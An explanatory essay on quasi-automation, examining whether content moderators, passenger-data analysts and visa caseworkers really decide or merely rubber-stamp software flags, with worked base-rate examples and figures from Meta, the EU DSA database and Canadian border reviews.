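# Content moderators and border officials as quasi-automated decision-makers

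## What quasi-automation means

Content moderators, border officers and visa caseworkers decide cases that software has already selected, ranked or labelled. A moderator decides whether a post stays on a social media platform, a border officer whether to question or search a traveller, and a visa caseworker whether to grant an applicant a visa. These people formally make the decisions, but how much they really decide is disputed.

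In May 2023 a news outlet in Pakistan posted a video on Facebook of a politician telling parliament that public officials, himself included, deserved hanging. Software at Meta, Facebook's owner, marked the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One moderator found no breach of the rules, but a second did. Meta's specialists then left the video up. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, upheld that decision in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) because the post served to raise awareness.

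Until 2020, the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a program it called the streaming tool to rate visa applications before caseworkers judged them. EIN, an immigration-law information service, lists the ratings as red for high risk, amber for medium and green for low. A caseworker who opened a red application for a visit visa still had to judge whether the applicant really meant to come for a short visit.

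The moderator and the caseworker are both reviewers, the people who formally decide a selected case. Reviewers may decide very little, a possibility that Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, named quasi-automation in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019). He defined it as including humans "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". Whether a job meets this definition depends on what the person contributes. A caseworker who refuses all red applications because they are red fits the definition, while one who reads the files and grants half of them does not.

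Wagner developed the idea through three cases. The first is the driver of a partly self-driving car, who has to take over when the software fails. The studies he cites found that a driver needs about 10 seconds to gain basic control and 30 to 40 to gain adequate control, which is too long if a crash is five seconds away. The other two cases are closer to administration, since they involve decisions about other people's files or requests: officers who search air passengers because software picked them out of booking data, and contractors who moderate Facebook. Wagner's article doesn't discuss visa caseworkers. Applying the term to them extends his use of it, but naturally enough, since they too sign decisions on files that software has rated.

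### Flags, thresholds and base rates

Suppose users upload 10,000 posts to a platform and 100 of them break a rule. The base rate, the share of all cases that the system is meant to find, is 1 per cent. Software scores every post from 0 to 100 and flags those above a threshold of 70 for attention. Suppose it is fairly good, flagging 80 of the 100 bad posts and only 5 per cent (495) of the 9,900 harmless ones. The review queue, the ordered list of flagged cases waiting for a person, then holds 575 posts, and 86 per cent of them are false positives, flagged posts that break no rule.

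A moderator who approves every flag in the queue removes 495 harmless posts. A flawless moderator overrules all 495 of those flags, but she can't catch the 20 bad posts the software missed, because they never reach her.

If the same software runs on a forum where 2,000 of 10,000 posts break the rule, it flags 1,600 of those and 400 of the rest, and the flawless moderator overrules one flag in five. The overrule rate changes only because the share of posts that break the rule is different.

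A flag, called a hit in passenger screening, can come from a user's complaint as well as from software. A platform can set a threshold above which the software acts alone. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), automated classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) decide what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a person. Visa offices use routing, which sends applications to different staff or different depths of checking according to predicted risk or complexity. The Home Office replaced its streaming tool with a routing system called the "interim workflow routing solution". *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*, by the British immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), examined this system.

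Two biases could lead a human reviewer to rubber-stamp a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing a flight task followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It adds that approving every decision one by one tends to become rubber-stamping as volume rises. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence that fits an initial rating. A caseworker given a file rated red might read all of it slowly and still notice only the gaps in the bank statements. More time would plausibly help against automation bias, but it is less clear that it would help a caseworker who is already looking carefully for evidence that fits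 the rating.

### The seven criteria

Wagner proposed seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. He drew some of their wording from guidance by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data-protection regulators.

1. The time a person has for the task. The less time, the more likely the arrangement is quasi-automated.
2. The person's qualification for that specific task. Less qualification points towards quasi-automation.
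3. The legal liability that the person carries if the task goes wrong. Here more is the bad sign, because heavy liability suggests that the organisation keeps a human around to take the blame when the software fails.
4. The support a person gets to do the work sustainably. Wagner is thinking of concentration, and of people who must make disturbing decisions quickly. More support, psychological or otherwise, counts against quasi-automation.
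5. Adaptation. The more the person has to fit in with the system, instead of working with a system that someone designed to serve its operator, the more quasi-automated it is.
6. Access to information. The person must have everything relevant to a correct decision, so a reviewer who sees a score and only part of the file is closer to a stamp.
7. Authority to change the decision, together with regular use of it. A reviewer who may overrule the software but very rarely does so probably has too little agency.

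The liability criterion is odd on its own, because a senior official with wide discretion, plenty of time and full personal responsibility would score worse on it than a clerk whom nobody could sue. Wagner argues later in the article that people with more agency should accept more liability, and that people with little agency should not have to bear much. He is therefore best read as objecting to a mismatch between liability and agency.

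Authority is the criterion closest to the definition of quasi-automation, because how people use their power to overrule the system is direct evidence of whether they are rubber-stamping its decisions. Time, training, support and information make rubber-stamping more or less likely. For example, a moderator with five seconds can still reject a flag on a photograph of a birthday cake, while a caseworker with an hour can sign whatever decision appears on the screen.

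Reviewers' agreement with the software is hard to interpret without knowing how many of its flags were wrong. In the two worked examples, a flawless moderator overrules 86 per cent of flags on one platform and 20 per cent on the other. With a really accurate system, she would almost never disagree, and so would count as a rubber stamp under Wagner's criterion. A proper test has to measure both how often reviewers rejected flags and how often the flags were wrong. The second is much harder to measure, since somebody has to establish the right answer independently of both the software and the reviewer.

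Wagner gives no weights or cut-offs. He does not say how many seconds are too few, or what to conclude about a job with ample time but no real authority. Even so, his list is more specific than most official policy of the period. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms and found that seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none of the seven defined the word precisely.

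### Why a rubber stamp worries Wagner

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and separate legal tests determine how much human involvement takes a decision outside that rule. Wagner is concerned that if safeguards apply only where no person takes part, an organisation can avoid them by adding a person. Someone whose post is removed or whose suitcase is searched may then lose any right to an explanation that the law attaches to automated decisions, because a human formally made the decision.

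In Wagner's account of European practice, police officers are held personally responsible for a mistaken search, while no framework makes the software's developers liable for its errors. He calls this way of thinking "binary liability", meaning that it faults either the human or the machine even though both shaped the outcome. If the officer takes the blame, nobody has much reason to fix the system that sent the officer to the wrong passenger. Wagner would extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automated decisions, and he suggests aviation as a model. EU rules on reporting aviation incidents call for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for honest mistakes in line with their training but are still held responsible for gross negligence.

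None of this requires bad intent, and Wagner is not quite consistent about whether companies have it. In the article he writes that companies *can* try to avoid safeguards this way, and he allows that Facebook may employ moderators partly because software cannot yet do the job. A few months later he went further, telling Canadian legislators that the reason for the human stamp was to evade regulation and human rights principles (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2019). He described people looking over an automated decision for "three to five seconds". The article contains no internal document or testimony from a company to support this claim about motive. The weaker claim, that the rules may not apply whatever anyone intended, doesn't require such evidence.

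Later papers make the same point about language. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes being a step in a decision process from overseeing it. A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the process. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" gives decision systems an appearance of safety that most deployed ones don't justify. Both arguments are conceptual; they clarify the concern but don't measure how often a moderator or an officer accepts the machine's output.

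### Three jobs at the border

"Border official" covers at least three kinds of work, and Wagner's discussion runs some of them together.

A passenger-data analyst usually works before the traveller arrives, using passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold on each passenger. Software compares or scores the records to produce hits, and the analyst decides which hits deserve action. An officer at the control desk has the traveller and passport in front of them while other people queue. Any hit reaches that officer as an instruction or warning from elsewhere. A visa caseworker reads an application in an office, typically well before any journey, and may never meet the applicant.

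The visa caseworker also starts from a different default. EIN reports from an inspection of British visit visas that the applicant must supply evidence that satisfies the decision-maker. Doubt therefore counts against the applicant, and a red rating is a reason for doubt. The Independent Chief Inspector's *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* reports about 2.9 million applications for entry clearance in 2015/16.

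These differences affect how much agency officers have. Wagner describes officers who choose the threshold of probability above which they check a passenger. In a note, he also describes officers who calibrate the system by adding a variable such as "ticket paid in cash" and seeing whether they catch more drug smugglers that day. People who can do that have considerable influence over who gets searched, though the officer who carries out the search may have none. Wagner acknowledges this influence but replies that it comes after the fact and does not help in the individual case, where the officer must search whomever the software suggests, if only to find out whether the software works. That seems right for the searching officer, but it is less convincing for whoever set the threshold, because that person made a real decision about thousands of passengers at once.

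Whether an official is rubber-stamping also depends on which decision is meant. An officer who searches every passenger the software flags and lets most of them go has rubber-stamped the decision to search, but not the verdict that they are smugglers. The search is already a serious intrusion for the passenger, so Wagner's point still holds, but it is narrower than the claim that "the machine decides".

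### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for the border case is thin. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, of 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller, and infers that officers would hardly have longer to assess a system's output. But the figure describes the control desk, where most travellers are unremarkable. It is a poor guide to how long an analyst has to study a hit hours before landing, or how long an officer has after taking someone aside. Wagner's central claim is that an officer would almost never ignore a lead from the system. He bases this on conversations with people who know the field and on published work on predictive policing. His account of who is liable also draws on conversations, with people who were implementing passenger-data rules in several EU countries or negotiating the agreements. These people may well have been right, but readers cannot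 check without a count of hits, searches and leads that officers dropped.

The moderation case has more evidence behind it, though the sources are mixed. They include newspaper and radio reports, a book on outsourced moderators in the Philippines, and Sarah Roberts's 2014 doctoral research, an early ethnography of the work. They describe low pay, a few seconds per item and, in the Philippines, thousands of cases a day. This is decent evidence about the conditions in Wagner's list, especially time and support, but it doesn't show that moderators agreed with the flag.

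For much of that period, it isn't clear what agreeing would have meant. Many of the flags came from users, and a complaint shows only that someone objected. In Wagner's account, the software influences moderation by selecting which complaints a person sees and by checking the moderators' answers for consistency afterwards. This gives it strong control over the queue and the worker, but a moderator might still keep or delete each picture on her own judgment. The Pakistani video shows that two moderators can reach opposite answers on the same flagged post. But that case went to the Oversight Board, so it is a poor guide to the millions that never do. Neither it nor the press reports Wagner uses can settle whether he is right. His criteria need to be tested separately for each job, and the most important test is whether reviewers reject the flags that are wrong.

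## How platforms choose which posts a person reviews

Moderators on a large platform see a small part of what users upload, and they don't choose which part. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, spent two years talking to six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, about how they choose posts for review. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes the typical process, though individual services depart from it in places.

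### From upload to decision

When a user uploads a picture, software compares it with a matching bank, a database of material the platform has already banned. The bank can hold fingerprints, which are short codes that software computes from the files, instead of the files themselves. Companies can therefore share entries for child abuse images without sharing the images. If the new picture's fingerprint matches an entry, the platform blocks it without human review, since a person has presumably already reviewed the original.

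A post that matches nothing usually appears within seconds. A classifier scores it, before or after publication, for how likely it is to break a rule. If the score is above a high threshold, the platform can let the software remove the post without human review. Platforms do this readily for spam but much less where context matters. Ofcom cites Pinterest's own figures for the last quarter of 2022, when fully automated tools made 99 per cent of the removals for spam but 3 per cent of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour. Some platforms also relied more on automatic removal at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic because they had fewer moderators at work.

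Users supply the other flags. Someone who reports a post is typically given a list of rules and picks the one they think it broke. Some platforms prioritise reports from trusted organisations. Ofcom found that some services regard user reports as less reliable than classifiers for certain harms. In the first quarter of 2023, automated flagging first detected 93.7 per cent of the videos that YouTube removed. That figure covers only how YouTube found the videos, and people may have made many of the decisions to remove them.

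Posts that score in a middle band, and posts that users have reported, wait for a moderator. They often stay up in the meantime, though the platform may show them to fewer people. Platforms rank the queue because reviewing posts in order of arrival would leave a fast-spreading video of a beating behind thousands of old complaints. Meta says it considers how likely a post is to break a rule, how fast users are sharing it and how severe the harm would be. These criteria can conflict. For example, a celebrity's mild insult may reach ten million people while a credible death threat reaches twelve. Whoever weights the criteria decides which post a moderator reviews first.

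The moderator then removes the post, leaves it up or passes it to a more senior colleague. A user whose post is removed can normally appeal, which leads to another review. Platforms also restore posts without an appeal when they find that a system has been removing too much. A few services have people check everything before publication, but Ofcom found this rare.

Wagner's term fits only the part of this process where a person decides. If software removes a post by itself, the decision is fully automated.

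### A million posts and two thresholds

Suppose users upload a million posts that match nothing in the bank, and 10,000 of them break a rule. The platform lets its software remove everything that scores above 95 out of 100. It sends posts scoring from 60 to 95 to the queue and does nothing about the rest. With invented but fairly plausible numbers, the posts might divide like this:

| Score | Break a rule | Harmless | Total | Outcome |
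|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 4,000 | 200 | 4,200 | Software removes them |
| 60 to 95 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 | A moderator decides |
| Below 60 | 2,000 | 973,800 | 975,800 | No review |

Moderators see 20,000 of the million posts, or 2 per cent. If they make no mistakes, they remove 4,000 and overrule the flags on the other 16,000. They can't restore the 200 harmless posts that the software removed unless the users who posted them appeal. The 2,000 bad posts scoring below 60 stay up unless a user reports them. If users report 3,000 low-scoring posts, the queue grows to 23,000, and 972,800 low-scoring posts still go unreviewed.

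If the platform lowers its upper threshold from 95 to 90, and 1,500 bad posts and 500 harmless ones scored in that range, the software now removes 6,200 posts, 700 of them wrongly. The queue shrinks to 18,000, and flawless moderators overrule 86 per cent of the software's flags instead of 80. The rate rises because the platform has taken away posts on which moderators mostly agreed with the software, not because they have become more independent.

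Staffing can create another cut-off that no engineer set. If the team can handle only 15,000 of the 20,000 posts queued in a day, the 5,000 lowest-ranked posts wait, and they may wait indefinitely if newer posts rank above them. Hiring more moderators would shorten the queue, but Ofcom points out that services may expect diminishing returns, because in a well-ranked queue the extra staff would be reviewing the less harmful posts.

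### How one decision spreads

When a moderator bans a picture or video, the platform may add its fingerprint to the matching bank, and software then removes later copies without another review. Moderators therefore don't have to watch every copy of a terrorist video. But if the platform adds a fingerprint by mistake, the software wrongly removes later copies too.

The Oversight Board dealt with such a mistake in its Colombian police cartoon decision of 2022. A Facebook user in Colombia had posted a cartoon of police officers beating a person with batons. Meta removed it 16 months later, after its software matched it to a copy that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank. The software also removed copies posted by other people, 215 of whom appealed. Of those appeals, 98 per cent succeeded, but each success restored only one post, and Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached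 the Board.

The case doesn't fit neatly into Wagner's scheme, because whether a human took part depends on whether one looks at the bank entry or the individual post. A person made the original decision, and may have thought about it, but later removals of copies were automatic.

Platforms also use reviewers' decisions as training labels, the examples from which a classifier learns what breaks a rule. A mistake that many reviewers share does much more damage than one wrong label among many thousands, because the classifier learns it as if it were the rule. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology on training data in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The labels were inconsistent and often inaccurate, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak the languages.

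EFF also cites a leaked Meta document, according to which classifiers for terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This most plausibly means that 77 per cent of the posts removed were harmless, since the software is very unlikely to have deleted three quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure is several years old, so it is weak evidence about the systems Meta uses now.

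Rubber-stamping would make the training problem worse. If a moderator approves a false flag without reading the post, the platform records a human judgement that the post broke a rule. If the platform then uses that record for training, the classifier learns from its own error. Because labels come largely from the queue, the classifier also gets little correction for the bad posts it scored below 60, unless the platform pays people to label a random sample of all posts.

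### How much do platforms automate?

The largest public record of moderation decisions comes from the EU. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post, and to file a version without personal data in a public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the format separates automated detection from automated decision, so a platform can report that software found a post and a person judged it. The platform can report the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

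In early September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months, with 43 per cent of decisions fully automated. The other 57 per cent include partially automated decisions, so people did not necessarily judge all of them carefully.

The 43 per cent figure covers online shops and marketplaces as well as social media. Unsafe or prohibited products and consumer information are among the three most reported kinds of violation, which suggests that shops and marketplaces file a large share of the statements. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected all 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed in the second half of 2025. That is about a sixth of the database's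 total for a later six-month period. One big shopping site could shift the overall percentage by changing how it removes listings, even if moderators at Facebook or TikTok worked as before.

Platforms that label quasi-automated decisions accurately should mark them "partially automated", but that label is too broad to identify them. It could cover a decision in which a moderator confirmed a flag in two seconds and one in which a moderator spent twenty minutes finding out what a slogan meant.

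The database also leaves out the decisions that would be most useful for testing Wagner's claim. Platforms file statements only when they restrict something, so the database does not record cases where a moderator rejects a flag and leaves the post alone. In the example with a million posts, the platform would file 8,200 statements, 51 per cent of them fully automated, but none for the 16,000 flags that moderators overruled.

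The labels themselves may be unreliable. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU database. X also reported some automation in its own documents and none in the database.

The companies may have used different definitions in the two places. For instance, a platform might call a removal partially automated because a person had once added the matching entry to a bank. The Colombian cartoon removals would then count as partially automated, even though nobody looked at the individual posts. This explanation is speculative, but it shows how much the percentages depend on a definition that readers of the database don't see.

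Research reviewed in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that platforms formally complied with the DSA but left out many optional details that would have made the database more useful. The European Commission has since tried to fix the inconsistencies by requiring a common template for the platforms' own reports, starting with the second half of 2025. The reports' content categories now match those in the database, and the Commission expects this to allow consistency checks at scale.

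Trujillo and colleagues ran such checks on the first reports under the new template. All eight platforms had problems with the quality of their data, and some had submitted contradictory information because they used different procedures for the reports and the database. The researchers couldn't resolve the contradictions from the database, since the statements contain no link to the posts. An outsider can't open a removed post to check whether a moderator read it, so the 43 per cent is best treated as self-reported.

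### Meta's move to language models

Until recently, software mostly matched files and scored posts, and people reviewed the posts with middling scores. Meta has begun to give those posts to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. This is a bigger change than a better classifier would be, because the models do reviews that people used to do.

The change started with less controversial posts. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Meta was using language models to screen posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules. Meta said this let reviewers concentrate on likelier violations.

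That is a sensible use of people's time, but it changes how their decisions look to outsiders. Suppose the model clears 10,000 of the 20,000 queued posts in the example, including 100 bad ones, which leaves the moderators with 3,900 bad posts and 6,100 harmless ones. If they make no mistakes, they now overrule 61 per cent of flags instead of 80 per cent. Someone who saw only the two percentages might think the moderators had become more deferential.

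Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* announced a broader plan to reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate and concentrate people on the most sensitive and difficult ones. It mentioned one test in which language models were better at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers.

Meta (2026) said in March 2026 that it would introduce its new AI systems over the next few years, once they had consistently outperformed its current methods. It would also rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators. Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and found 5,000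 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

In 2025, language models took over roughly half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta wanted to raise the share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of 2026, a deadline that heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* also gives. The 2025 figure excludes everything that software already handled alone, so in the example it would mean 10,000 of the 20,000 queued posts.

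Meta told the newspaper that in tests since March its language models had made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and caught 10 per cent more violations. These figures don't appear in its March announcement, and they are hard to judge without the underlying rates. Making 13 per cent fewer errors could mean getting 17.4 per cent of decisions wrong instead of 20 per cent, or 1.74 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The models could also do much better than people on English-language scams, for example, and worse on Arabic satire, which an average would not show.

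How Meta decided what counted as an error also matters. Its models learned partly from reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, according to heise online. A model can do better than the individual reviewers it learned from, because fatigue doesn't affect it and their random mistakes partly cancel out. But if reviewers share a misunderstanding, the model will probably learn it, and if the test treats similar reviewers' answers as correct, the misunderstanding will count as a success. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and it is unclear which model the 13 per cent describes.

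Meta's prevalence estimates depend partly on how reviewers label the samples. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent, without any clear change in what users were posting. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta plans to use AI for this measurement too. That may make the labels more consistent, but if related models both moderate the posts and label the samples, they could easily make the same mistakes.

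According to the same report, wrongful removals were less than 0.1 per cent of content in late 2025, apart from a short period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. The percentage is low partly because Meta divides by everything that users produced, which it puts at hundreds of billions of items a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1 per cent is 200 million. In the example with a million posts, wrongful removals are only 0.02 per cent of all posts but nearly 5 per cent of what the software removed by itself, and the second figure is more relevant to a user whose post has been removed.

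According to The Decoder, Meta employees object that the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and one insider told the Financial Times that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Heise online reports that critics inside the company also say it has too few measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputes. Informants say the motive for the rollout is to save billions of dollars, while Meta says it is quality.

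Neither the anonymous complaints nor the unpublished tests are strong evidence, but both could be accurate. Models that make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people would still make many at Meta's scale, and employees would notice them.

Publishing the tests would help settle the matter. The Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, asked Meta to do this in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, shortly after the March announcement. They thought the plan could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material. But they wanted Meta to show how the models perform across different cultures and in conflict zones, where a single average would be of little use. The Board had already recommended continual evaluation of automated moderation for the users most at risk.

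### Which cases are left for people

Meta says that people will keep making the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. If it gives those reviewers enough time and real authority, they will do much more than rubber-stamp automated decisions. Human reviewers will probably keep handling posts like the speech in the Pakistani parliament for a while, because seeing why that speech should stay up takes some knowledge of Pakistani politics.

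It is less clear whether the remaining work will be more bearable. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, in *Inside content moderation*, cite research finding that the cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing. Meta predicts some relief, because its systems can take over repetitive reviews of graphic material. Both could happen. Software can recognise the hundredth copy of an execution video without anyone watching it. A new video of violence that may or may not be real is much more likely to reach a person, who may have to watch it several times.

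The shift also removes some of the jobs that best fit Wagner's description. A moderator who confirms obvious spam all day adds little to the software's decision, and when a language model takes over the task, the decision becomes openly automated. The remaining moderators review posts where the right decision is often disputed, so they may agree with the software less often than before.

Some of the most influential human decisions in this system concern the software rather than individual posts. Meta expects its experts to design, train and evaluate the new systems, and people also have to choose the thresholds and decide what enters a matching bank. These people resemble Wagner's officer who sets the threshold for searching passengers. A moderator who hears appeals usually has much narrower authority. In the Colombian case, reviewers restored nearly every copy of the cartoon that was appealed,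 but the software kept removing the others.

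## How border systems choose which travellers an officer examines

Passenger screening starts with passenger name records (PNR), which hold unverified information supplied by passengers. They can include the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, means of payment, seat number and baggage. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) describes how EU countries use these records to look for terrorists and serious criminals under the PNR Directive, a 2016 law whose scope the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in 2022. Airlines send the records to a national office called a Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure, which gives the police time to prepare an arrest.

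Software then checks the passenger records against watchlists and other databases of wanted people and documents, including the Schengen Information System, which European countries share, and Interpol's database of lost and stolen travel documents. It also checks bookings against risk rules, which are combinations of features that investigators associate with a crime. One rule might pick out passengers who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug smugglers often use. A match with a database or a rule is called a hit.

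After a watchlist hit, an analyst mainly has to establish whether the passenger is the person on the list or someone with the same name. After a rule hit, the analyst has no such fact to look up and has to judge whether something true of the passenger, such as having paid cash, is significant.

Even a correct identification can lead to an unjustified stop if the traveller shouldn't be on the list. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency found that the government had kept people on Canada's no-fly list without proper justification. An analyst who only confirms a name and date of birth wouldn't discover that a listing was unjustified.

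Canada's border agency once gave each passenger a risk score and flagged the high scorers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. It has since moved to risk rules, which it calls scenarios. The software selects only passengers who match every condition in a scenario, so the number selected depends on how broadly someone has written the conditions. Some conditions exclude hardly anyone, and NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* gives the example of travelling on a passport.

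### From a hit to a stop

EU law requires a person to review each hit before the authorities act on it. Canada has the same review stage. According to NSIRA, an analyst at the border agency's targeting centre queries government databases and can search social media and other open sources. The analyst must also ask other Canadian departments and US Customs and Border Protection for information if the hit concerns national security, and may do so in other cases.

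The analyst tries to "negate" the risk, in the agency's word. Suppose a scenario selects a woman because her route to Toronto is longer and more expensive than necessary. If the analyst finds that she broke the journey to visit her sister, they can drop the hit. The analyst needs a reason like this to clear her. Otherwise the suspicion stands, even if the searches turn up nothing either way, and the analyst issues a target, a notice to airport officers about whom to examine and why.

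Officers at the airport must send a targeted passenger to secondary examination. An officer there asks increasingly searching questions and may, with a manager's approval, search luggage or a phone. This officer can't decline the referral but has considerable influence over the outcome. For example, a passenger targeted for an odd route may explain it and leave.

### A million passengers and a hundred targets

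Serious criminals are probably much rarer among air passengers than rule-breaking posts are on a platform, so false positives make up an even larger share of the hits. If a million passengers include 100 whom the authorities would want to stop, software that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else will produce 90 correct hits and about 5,000 false ones.

| | Hit | No hit | Total |
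|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,090 hits, or 1.8 per cent, are real. If officers examined everyone with a hit, they would stop about 56 innocent passengers for each real target.

If the software wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary passengers, a tenfold improvement, it would produce 590 hits, 85 per cent of them still false. If the million passengers included 1,000 real targets, 15 per cent of the original software's hits would be real. The same software may therefore look much better at finding undeclared cash than at finding terrorists.

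### How many hits analysts drop

In the EU in 2019, automated checks flagged 0.59 per cent of the passengers whose data the authorities had collected. After review, the Passenger Information Units passed on 0.11 per cent of the original total to the police or other authorities. The table shows these shares, and those for 2018, alongside the one proportion NSIRA was able to publish for Canada.

| | Passengers flagged | Passed on after review | Share of flagged passengers passed on |
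|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 19% |
| Canada, 2019–20 | not public | not public | 15% |

Travelweek's *Canada's new air passenger screening flags thousands* reported 2,350 targets among more than 7.5 million air travellers in the first quarter of 2015–16. That is about 0.03 per cent, although the article gives it as 0.3 per cent.

Going by the proportions in the last column, analysts dropped more than four in five hits. This counts against Wagner's claim that officers follow every lead, at least if a lead means a raw hit. He describes police officers receiving the software's output and searching the passenger, and hardly mentions the analysts who work between the software and the airport.

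His claim may still be right about the officer at the airport, since in Canada the referral is compulsory. But that officer carries out a colleague's decision, and if the colleague really examined the case, the system as a whole is not quasi-automated.

It is harder to tell how much judgement the analysts used, because the European Commission doesn't separate watchlist hits from rule hits. Dropping a watchlist hit because the passenger and the wanted person have different dates of birth is a useful check but takes little discretion, and such cases could make up most of the dropped hits. The Commission also warns that countries didn't compile their statistics in a standard way, so the figures aren't suitable for much quantitative analysis.

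Analysts can also drop four-fifths of hits and still pass on far more false hits than real ones. Suppose the analysts in the worked example pass on 950 of the 5,090 hits, roughly the European proportion for 2019, including all 90 real ones. Officers then stop 860 innocent passengers, about nine in ten of those stopped.

The small shares of passengers flagged don't support the European Commission's conclusion that the systems pick out high-risk passengers without getting in the way of honest ones. The software in the example flags 0.51 per cent of passengers, a smaller share than the real systems did in 2019, and 98 per cent of its hits are wrong. To judge accuracy, one must know how many flagged passengers turned out to be criminals, which *Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) doesn't require countries to report. They must report at least the number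 of passengers whose data they collected and exchanged, and the number they identified for further examination.

The Commission does describe successes, using cases supplied by national authorities. In one, investigators wrote a risk rule after arresting some drug smugglers, and the rule picked out a passenger who was unknown to the police and was carrying 4 kg of heroin. These cases show that a risk rule can work, but not how often it does.

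In several countries, the police told analysts in the Passenger Information Units little about what happened to the passengers the analysts had referred to them, citing confidentiality, data protection and unfinished investigations. One country reported that its police and other authorities saw no legal basis for sharing results on individual cases.

This weakens Wagner's argument that officers must follow every lead to find out whether the software works, since analysts can't learn from a search if they never hear the result. Officers may still follow every lead for other reasons, such as fear of being the one who let a terrorist through.

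### Do the analysts improve on the software?

Canada records more about what happens after a stop. NSIRA found that, on average, a quarter of targets led to an enforcement action or useful intelligence. If analysts reviewed 1,000 passengers and issued targets for 150 of them, about 38 of those targets would lead to one of these outcomes.

Nobody gave the 850 passengers the analysts dropped the same examination as the remaining 150, so the figures don't show whether the analysts raised the success rate from about 4 per cent to 25. If the analysts had dropped passengers at random, the remaining 150 might have produced results just as often. The agency doesn't track passengers who escaped targeting and whom officers later caught by other means, so it can't tell how many offenders the analysts cleared.

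The agency also does not record the results of random examinations. Targeting would add nothing if officers found something on a quarter of the passengers they stopped at random, but it would be a great improvement if they found something on only one in a hundred. The lower rate seems much more likely, but the agency has no figures to show it.

The success rate is also less informative than it looks, because a result doesn't necessarily mean that the passenger broke a rule, and many results concerned something other than the original suspicion. An officer looking for drugs might, for example, find a problem with a visa. The rate ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 per cent of targets across the 12 scenarios that NSIRA examined closely. A low rate may be acceptable for terrorism, where one success matters a great deal, but then the agency needs other evidence that the scenario works.

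### What the analyst takes on trust

NSIRA looked for that evidence in the files behind the 12 scenarios and found an adequate justification for only one. Four scenarios relied on information more than five years old. For nine, the agency couldn't locate at least one of the documents it had cited. One scenario relied partly on speculative claims from an opinion article. For four scenarios, nothing in the file showed that anyone matching the conditions had ever broken the law.

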